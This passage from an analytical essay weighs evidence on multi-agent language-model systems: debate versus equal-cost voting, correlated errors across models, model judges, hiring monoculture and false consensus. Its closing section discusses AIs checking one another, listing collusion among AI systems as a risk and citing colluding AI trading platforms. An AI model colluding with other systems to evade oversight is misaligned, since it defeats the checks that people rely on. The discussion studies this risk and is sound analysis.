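In a debate, each agent answers the question, reads the other agents' answers, and revises its own, usually over several rounds. Feng and colleagues end the debate by asking the model that did best on a separate set of questions to summarise the final answers. In mixture-of-agents, a simpler method, several agents answer separately, and another agent reads all their answers and writes a combined one. This method has little in common with the mixture-of-experts design used inside single models.

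Orchestration divides the work instead of repeating it. A lead model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents, which may have tools such as web search or a program for running code. The orchestrator then either assigns more work or writes the answer.

Two other methods combine models at a lower level. One averages the probabilities that several models give to each possible next token and chooses the token from that average, which requires the models to have largely the same vocabulary of tokens. The other, merging, combines the parameters of models that share an architecture, such as three versions of one base model, each trained further on a different subject. Merging produces a single model that draws on the training of all of them, so developers only have to run one model.

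Commercial systems mix these methods. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (SinapisAI, 2026) describes Mio 1.0 Lite, which coordinates low-cost Chinese models. Mio estimates each model's strengths from limited testing, then either picks one model for a task or calls several in turn, choosing the next based on earlier results and the remaining budget. SinapisAI reports that Mio had the highest average score and the lowest average cost of the methods it compared on nine public benchmarks. On each benchmark, Mio's cost per request was 73.7% to 97.5% lower than the best-scoring alternative's. If these company figures for its own product hold up, they are evidence that choosing well among models can save money, which is a weaker claim than that models reason better together.

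### Comparisons at equal cost

Five agents that debate for three rounds produce fifteen answers, while a single agent normally produces one, so the extra attempts alone could explain a higher score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of separate attempts that would use as many tokens as a debate:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of an ordinary attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term accounts for the agents' own answers, and the second accounts for the tokens they read from everyone else's answers in the previous round. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, a debate uses as many tokens as 35 separate attempts. A fair test would compare the debate's answer with the result of a vote over 35 answers from the single model.

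Few published comparisons are this strict. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies containing 516 multi-agent configurations. Compared with repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget, the teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and they did not beat the alternative in 74% of 474 comparisons. In the comparisons that reported both a single attempt and repeated sampling, teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling.

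One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that debate can look useful if it is compared only with single attempts. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time, and debates among five agents were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five agents' first answers, which they gave before seeing each other's, was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation than the debate.

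The average of −4.2 points describes only these nine studies. Six of them are sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Teams trailed repeated sampling by an average of 5.1 points, but they trailed by only 1.2 points in the two studies that matched a specific resource, such as thinking tokens. One study favoured teams, by 2.0 points, but it matched computing costs only roughly and not question by question.

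Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with eight billion parameters. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, debate was right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate attempts was right 58.1% of the time and used 13,982 tokens. The difference is too small to show that debate lowered accuracy, but the experiment suggests that debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 3.5 points. Mixture-of-agents was clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below the estimated accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens.

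Debate also made mistakes harder to notice. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts. A user who trusted unanimous answers would be wrong far more often after a debate.

In theory, discussion should help little when every agent has the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the transcript of such a debate contains no information about the answer beyond what the agents already had. Everything in it comes from the shared input and from random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing information cannot create more of it, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from reading the debate.

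Unlike ideal reasoners, real models often get more out of the same input by working on it for longer, and debate is one way to do this. The proof therefore does not show that voting must beat debate when both use the same amount of compute, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

In a broader test, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions required several linked facts, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families.

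With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8%, and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, single agents averaged 42.6%, barely ahead of teams whose members had different roles, which averaged 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, when debate averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say this is too few for useful reasoning.

Some teams did better than the averages suggest. On the harder benchmark, with a limit of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%, while the ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed most of the difference. Gemini's token counts were approximate, and systems could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. Single agents generally used fewer thinking tokens than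 the teams, so the difference in token use did not favour them.

Teams became more useful when the input was badly corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in Qwen3's input with random ones, a team that worked through the problem in steps overtook the single agent. The same happened when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. Breaking a problem into steps seems to help a model separate good information from bad.

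An error analysis suggests that single agents and teams have different weaknesses. Of 1,175 questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent got 389 right and a step-by-step team got 337 right, but at least one of them was right on 461. Teams considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as single agents did, and were more likely to drift away from the question. Single agents kept closer to the question but sometimes considered too few possibilities. A judge who could always pick the correct answer from the two would raise accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but the experiment had no such judge.

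In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a popular type of team made up of a planner, an executor that takes the actions, and a critic, all copies of one model with seven billion parameters. They gave the team and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, then tested both on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team succeeded on 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task.

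The planner and critic added almost nothing. The search for better prompts left the prompts for both roles empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. On a second benchmark, an online shopping simulation, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be chance. The same small model filled every role, so Dylan and colleagues tested the effect of assigning roles rather than the effect of diversity. Their results provide little evidence about teams in which the critic knows something the executor does not.

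### When each agent has part of the evidence

Discussion should be most valuable when agents start with different information. Suppose three agents each see the result of one coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help, but knowing all three gives the answer, so agents that share what they saw can always be right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether language models can benefit from sharing in this way. The task was to choose the best of four candidates. Each of five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The agents were again copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and there were 200 test cases.

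| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | None |
| Debate with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of five agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 attempts | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate did better than voting, but worse than choosing at random. Voting did badly because each agent's share of the evidence was misleading. Adding more votes only made the wrong candidate more likely to win, as the jury theorem predicts when voters do worse than chance. Debate's lead over voting is also uncertain. It was 7.3 points in the planned analysis, but a stricter estimate put it at 3.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

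The debates failed because the agents did not share all their information. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The agents also confirmed one another's mistakes. When all five favoured the wrong candidate, an agent almost never changed its choice in a real debate, but did so 63% of the time when it received irrelevant messages instead. Another small model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, got none of 50 cases right in debate and all of them right with the full evidence. Newer and larger models, which this experiment did not test, may share information better.

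In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in 11 models from seven providers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They designed 32 tasks, such as finding a path through a map, that one model could usually solve when given all the facts. They then split the facts in half between two copies of the model and let the copies exchange messages. They call the drop in score the collaboration tax.

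When working in pairs, the weakest models lost about half of their individual performance, and even the strongest lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks, where the two agents had to agree on how to describe positions, and the least on puzzles with a fixed set of constraints. When pairs failed, they tended to make claims that neither agent's facts supported, ask too few questions, neglect to combine what they knew, and accept an answer without checking it. Prompts aimed at these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss.

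Sun and colleagues compare each pair of models with a single model that has all the facts, which is the right comparison when one model could have them. When the material is too long for one model, or different organisations hold it and will not share it, a pair may be the only option. But the results show that getting models to disagree and coordinate well takes effort. Models do not resent one another, but without that effort they misinterpret one another's messages and defer too readily.

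### Results that favour teams

The best evidence for teams comes from systems that divide up work. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a team built from copies of Qwen3 8B. An orchestrator planned the work and assigned it to three sub-agents, one that searched the web, one that ran code and one that read files. The study compared this team with two single models that had direct access to the same tools, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. In the results below, the orchestrator and both single models reasoned in writing before acting.

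| Benchmark | 8B team | Single 8B model | Single 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (everyday tasks that need tools) | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that link several facts) | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

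The team beat the single model of its own size on all five benchmarks, by wide margins on science and mathematics. It beat the much larger model on mathematics, tied it on GAIA and trailed it on the other three. The mathematics lead may rest on few questions, since the scores are consistent with a 60-problem test, where a ten-point difference would be six problems.

The team used about 43% fewer tokens than the single 8B model, so extra computation does not explain these results. It used fewer because it kept a short summary of its progress, while the single model reread its entire history after every step. A single agent could also keep a summary, but the researchers did not test one that did, so it is unclear how much the division of labour contributed.

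The orchestrator mattered much more than the other members. On GAIA, an 8B orchestrator scored 23.0% with either 1.7B or 8B sub-agents and 23.6% with 32B sub-agents. Letting the sub-agents reason in writing barely helped. The system looks more like one competent planner with good tools than a community of equals. The results are evidence that a well-designed system can make up for a smaller model. However, Żywot and colleagues used models from only one family, so they did not test whether models from different families help one another.

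Feng and colleagues used collaboration to train different models. Three models answer questions together through routing, debate or another method, and each then trains on the group's answers. The improved models repeat the process, for up to three rounds. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the collaborating systems by 14.9%. With routing and debate, groups of specialised models improved by about 20% and groups of general-purpose models by about 10%, which fits the idea that members should have different strengths.

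These gains are measured against the systems' own earlier versions, not against a single model that received the same amount of extra training. Some of the initial teams were also weak baselines. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, debate among the specialised models started at 76.5%, while the same models working alone averaged 82.4%. On a harder mathematics benchmark, debate started ahead, at 81.3% compared with 77.4% for the models alone.

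The loop makes the choice between one model and many less clear-cut. After training, a user can run just one of the improved models and keep much of the benefit of collaboration. Developers could therefore accept Singer and Garzino Demo's argument about how discoveries happen and still sell one model, using a team of models to train it. But models that train on the same group answers may grow more alike, so the next round of collaboration would add less. Feng and colleagues tried to limit this by also training each model on some of its own answers.

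### One model that argues with itself

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, introduced the idea of a "society of thought", a debate between viewpoints in a model's written reasoning. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked on both this study and the historical argument. With Benjamin Bratton, they treat the debate as evidence that reasoning is social even inside one model. The conversational habits grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, not for reasoning in this way.

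A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Singer and Garzino Demo cite experiments in which a model biased towards a wrong answer often wrote a plausible justification that did not mention the bias. The debate in a model's written reasoning could therefore be partly a style of writing. But Evans and colleagues report a causal link between the debate and accuracy, which suggests that the style itself contributes to accuracy.

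A model that debates with itself is still one model by most useful standards, because it has one set of parameters and one developer, and all its viewpoints draw on the same information. *PACE* classifies this kind of reasoning as more thinking by a single agent, since it counts a system as multi-agent only if one line of reasoning can read the output of another. In the experiments with reasoning models, the single agents may already have been debating internally. If so, their success against teams is evidence that the argument can often take place inside one model, where nothing gets lost in messages between agents, rather than evidence against argument as a way to reason. Societies of thought therefore support Evans and colleagues on how reasoning works. But they weaken the case for building many models, except where the models have learned different things or make different mistakes, because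 an internal debate cannot supply what a model never learned.

### Teams of people and models

People are an obvious source of different knowledge. Evans and colleagues call a partnership between people and AI a "centaur", which may have one person directing many agents or many people sharing one. The most thorough early evidence was discouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

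When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to work better than using either alone. When the AI was more accurate, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they could not tell when to overrule it. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and did relatively better at creating content. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, and as AI improves, human intervention should make results worse on more tasks.

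Later studies are more encouraging about some arrangements. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. This result is encouraging for AI as a colleague but less so for human teamwork, since a model could replace the second person.

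Zöller and colleagues, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), combined diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases from doctors and five language models. The doctors and models judged the cases separately, so a model's wrong answer could not influence a doctor's diagnosis. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, groups of doctors, single models or groups of models. The researchers attributed this to the different kinds of mistakes that doctors and models made. When one missed the correct diagnosis, the other often supplied it.

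## Whether today's models differ enough to correct one another

A team made up only of models can correct its members' errors, as the mixed groups of doctors and models did, if those members make different mistakes. Measurements show that models from rival companies share many of their errors, even though the companies train them separately. How many they share depends on the task.

### Measuring shared errors

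How often two models give the same answer is a misleading measure of their similarity, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Suppose two models answer questions with four options and their errors are independent. They agree on about 33% of questions if each is right half the time, and on about 81% if each is right 90% of the time, even though their errors are independent in both cases.

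One way to compare models' errors is to test whether they fail on the same questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found that the correlation between any two models' patterns of success and failure ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Another way is to test whether two models that both fail give the same wrong answer. This matters for voting because models that fail together can still be outvoted if their wrong answers differ.

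*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether over 350 models make the same mistakes. Its data included the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

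Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while coming from the same company added 2.2. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 points, and the same increase in accuracy added only 1.4. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

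The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how alike the models are. It assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, but test writers usually include some that are meant to mislead. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate the similarity, because two accurate models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a growing share of recorded errors as models improve, so they may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Still, if many models choose the same wrong option for any reason, it can win a vote among them.

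### How much a panel of models gains

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different developers, for the probability of 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and their outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average. The formula for the effective number gives

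3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

so the three models were worth about 1.18 independent ones. Spiro's own estimate is slightly higher, at about 1.3.

Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation alone cannot show this. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Suppose two models guess at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors correlate at about 0.86. The figure of 1.18 is a fair guide to how little averaging helps on these questions, but it does not measure shared misconceptions. Better evidence of shared misconceptions is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 points on average.

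In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Most of a model's error was specific to the question, so repeated attempts missed by a similar amount in the same direction. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65.

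Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing different models reduced error more than adding copies of one model. A team of thirty copies typically had 1.7% less error than a single agent, while a team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those same models. But the mixed team was no better than a team of copies of the best of the five, and none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly more accurate than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

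Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, putting 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote answered 84.3% correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help and that greater reliability must come from better models or giving models access to legal sources.

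That conclusion is too strong. The vote scored almost ten points higher than the 15 models' individual average of 74.6%, and only four models beat it. A lawyer who did not know which models were best would have done well to rely on the vote.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they take this to mean that the group had the answers but voting failed to pick them out. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions, so the 98.4% figure is almost no help in estimating how much a better way of combining the answers could gain.

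Panels have done better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had the Chinese model Qwen3-235B attempt each problem 12 times, then compared ways of choosing among the attempts. One was to take Qwen3's most common answer. Another was to take the most common answer from a panel of four models (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), each of which had solved the problem once without seeing the others' work.

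| Test | Qwen3's most common answer | Panel's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (198 expert science questions) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The difference on the science questions could be due to chance. Liu reports that panels of different models kept their advantage when the comparison matched panels for size and accuracy. This suggests that part of the gain came from the models making different mistakes, not just from the panel including better models.

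### Models that grade other models

Shared errors also distort the grades when one model is used to judge another, which is common practice. Kim and colleagues took each company's most accurate model on Helm as a judge and used its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

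A panel of models can judge better than a single model. In *RegioZH* (2026), a study of regional Chinese expressions, human annotators checked how three models had graded 100 explanations of terms and classified 100 errors. The models' majority vote matched the annotators on 87% of the grades and 84% of the error classifications, more often than any single model did.

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each pair of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, but each model scored only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. A school that checked one model's diagnoses only against a second model's would have overestimated their reliability.

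Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model, from Google, and a Qwen model, from Alibaba, were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The study also replaced a single judge with teams of models. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the team whose errors overlapped least with the single judge's, and by 3 points with the team whose errors overlapped most. The most useful difference was between a model that often gave no verdict and one that usually gave one, though this finding rests on only six set-ups.

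### Monoculture in hiring

In a monoculture, many institutions depend on one model or on models that behave alike, so they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In their first simulation, every firm hired for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking.

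If all 20 firms used one model, they would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the rest. If each firm ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none.

Using different models therefore spread opportunities much more widely than using one, but left far more people without an interview than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. The simulation does not separate them from good candidates whom the models misjudged, so the 20% figure does not estimate unfair rejections.

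In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. Monoculture now had some advantages for applicants. Those who got offers tended to get several and could choose the job they preferred. Applying widely also mattered less. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

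Among the markets that used models, firms did worst when they all used the same one, because they hired fewer of the applicants human raters considered best. Firms did best with the latest model from each company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Monoculture could also spread to people who consult models before making their own judgements. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their movement towards the actual outcomes explained the shift. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the models had no influence.

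### Why models make the same mistakes

Spiro suggests three causes: developers train on much of the same public internet, use human feedback in similar ways, and build on the same basic design, the transformer. Another likely cause is training models on text written by other models, which can pass on errors along with skills. Spiro did not try to separate these explanations, and the effects of company and architecture that Kim and colleagues found fit all of them.

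If models learn their mistakes from human writing, they should have human biases. Spiro found some evidence that they do. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters and the models had similar biases across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. But with only five topics, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

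Models can be even more alike on obscure subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about the features of 300 writing systems and measured how far their answers departed from the actual frequency of each feature. The departures correlated at 0.94 on average. The models' raw error rates were less alike, so the models were similar mainly in the direction of their mistakes. Developers may have few sources on rare scripts, which would make such errors hard to avoid.

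Other shared errors come from the questions. Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law depended on a document the models did not have or a court ruling too recent for their training data. One contained an answer option that gave a percentage as thirty in words and ten in figures. Adding more models would not solve any of these problems, though a search tool could help with the first two.

Other kinds of models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that forecast the course of COVID-19. Their combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline. The reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent.

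### Models from different countries

Models from different countries differ in what they know, at least about local culture. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse than Chinese ones on traditional Chinese culture. The gap was largest on fill-in-the-blank questions and on questions about the deeds of famous people.

Models can also make different kinds of mistakes. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked six models to choose English equivalents for Chinese internet slang. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely to choose a literal translation. Across the six models, literal translations made up a smaller share of errors when the instructions were in Chinese. A user may therefore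 get somewhat different errors from the same model by asking in another language.

There is less evidence about general subjects. Manrique and colleagues found that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave answers similar to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and concluded that similarity depends on a model's ability rather than on the company that made it. But the researchers measured similarity by overall agreement, and these were the four most accurate models, so their answers would have been similar even if their mistakes were unrelated. Liu's panel had three Chinese models and one American model, but Liu did not compare it with an equally accurate panel from one country. So it is unclear whether models from different countries correct one another any better than models from different companies in the same country.

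### Choosing models for their differences

One remedy is to select models for what they add to a group. Turkmen and colleagues build a panel one model at a time, always adding the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. For true-or-false questions, and assuming that errors are unrelated to which answer is correct, the value of adding model j to a group S is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

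Y is the correct answer, X stands for the models' answers, and E records which models are wrong. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term increases with accuracy, and the second lowers the total when answers repeat those the group has already given. The third is positive because someone who knows which models tend to fail together can give less weight to their agreement.

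A model that answers 80% of true-or-false questions correctly provides about 0.28 bits of information per question when half the answers are "true". An exact copy of that model would add no information. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, a method that accounts for how models' errors are related chose better panels than simply taking the most accurate models. Its main drawback is that the user needs questions with known answers to measure how the errors are related.

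Choosing models that differ also helps little if they are much less accurate. When teams of five models answered the Fermi problems, a team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98, and hardly at all on how similar their errors were. But these models varied widely in ability, and selecting for difference makes more sense when the candidates are about equally good.

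Easier ways of creating diversity have helped little. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which made answers four times as spread out but changed the teams' error by only about 1%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of one model different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found that this did not solve the problem of correlated errors. These results are evidence against two of the methods that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, random sampling and varied prompts.

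Their third method, varying the training or design of the models, has more support. The results on Chinese slang suggest that data in other languages could help where local sources contain knowledge missing from English text. Differences in architecture seem to help modestly. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture agreed on errors 7.6 points more often than other pairs. Most leading models are still transformers, so comparing them does not show how much a radically different system could add.

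When all available models share an error, real data may be more useful than another model. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that predict how people in different countries would answer surveys. It found that 58% of the variation in error was common to the models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. The study used real survey results from seven countries to estimate the models' usual error on each question, then subtracted it from their predictions for other countries. This reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129.

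### When agreement is evidence

The Collective Intelligence Project has built a tool called PluralPrompt that sends a question to several models, displays their replies side by side and identifies the consensus view. Hadfield, in *Collective Intelligence with LLMs*, presents it as a quicker version of asking one chatbot after another, as many people already do. The project has used it to compare prompts and to choose a framework for developing an application. Hadfield notes that the tool finds where models already agree and does not simulate a group reaching a decision.

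Users should take less confidence from a consensus when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they choose among wrong options at random, an answer they share is right 87% of the time. That falls to 74% if their successes and failures correlate at 0.5, near the middle of the range in *The ORCA Benchmark*, and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm. Agreement then adds only about half as much confidence as it would if the models were independent.

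Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when many different wrong answers are possible. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong attempts at an open-ended problem can produce many different answers, so the correct one can be the most common even if fewer than half the attempts reach it. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong attempts give the same answer, so the correct one needs a majority.

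Liu expresses the danger of a false consensus in a formula. Let s be the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. The probability that all M models agree on that answer is

s^M × the probability that all M models are wrong

For example, three models that are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on 2.7% of questions if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.5, this rises to 15% in Liu's model. All three give the same wrong answer on about 2% of questions if s is 0.5, and on about 11% if s is 0.9.

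Liu's four models never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to any of the 60 AIME problems. They did so on 3% of the GPQA science questions, 4% of the olympiad problems and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to its multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. But GPQA is also multiple-choice and has fewer options, so shared misconceptions or faulty questions are a more likely explanation.

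Repeated answers from a single model are weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed experiments in which 53 students put each question to a model 50 times. In 77% of GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models are more accurate, but in any model, a small preference for a wrong option is enough to make it the most common answer over many attempts.

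Models may also be more reliable about comparisons than about absolute levels. *Wrong Together* used disagreement among models to predict which of their survey estimates were wrong. The predictions scored 0.87 for comparisons and 0.71 for absolute levels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An error that is the same in every country cancels out when two countries are compared, but it affects every absolute estimate without causing any disagreement.

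PluralPrompt's consensus should therefore be most useful for questions with a definite answer and many possible mistakes, such as calculations. It is less useful for choosing a software framework, because the models may all recommend whichever one appears most often in their training data. In that case, their agreement is mainly evidence of the framework's popularity.

A second experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project illustrates the problem. In a simulated deliberation, 25 AI participants with different instructions chose an advisory panel for first contact with whales. They agreed almost unanimously on five experts, one of whom, the primatologist Frans de Waal, had died in March 2024. Hadfield suggests that thinking together seems always to be better than thinking alone. But in this case, although there was no single correct panel, the group made a factual mistake that a quick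 search would have caught.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, however similar their training. PluralPrompt shows the individual replies as well as the consensus, so users can see which answers to check first.

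## Whether many AIs can keep one another in check

Models with different weaknesses might catch one another's misconduct as well as one another's mistakes. Some supporters of plural systems think this would make a world with many AIs safer than a world with one. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems can detect one another's faults.
2. Their faults are largely independent, so a faulty system usually has sound ones around it.
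3. They will not collude.
4. A system whose parts are all acceptable is acceptable as a whole.

Evans and colleagues make the best case that AIs can keep one another in check. Developers now align a model largely by training it on people's ratings of its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They say this method cannot scale to billions of agents. Human societies depend less on individual virtue than on institutions such as courts and markets, and Evans and colleagues want AI systems to work within similar institutions, with people in some of the roles.

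They base their proposal for overseeing AI on the separation of powers in the US constitution. Governments would run AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency, equity and due process, and use them to audit the systems of companies and other branches of government. Private systems would also audit public ones. For example, a labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups, and a court's AI might check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They describe the alternative as a financial regulator whose staff use spreadsheets to police AI trading platforms that collude.

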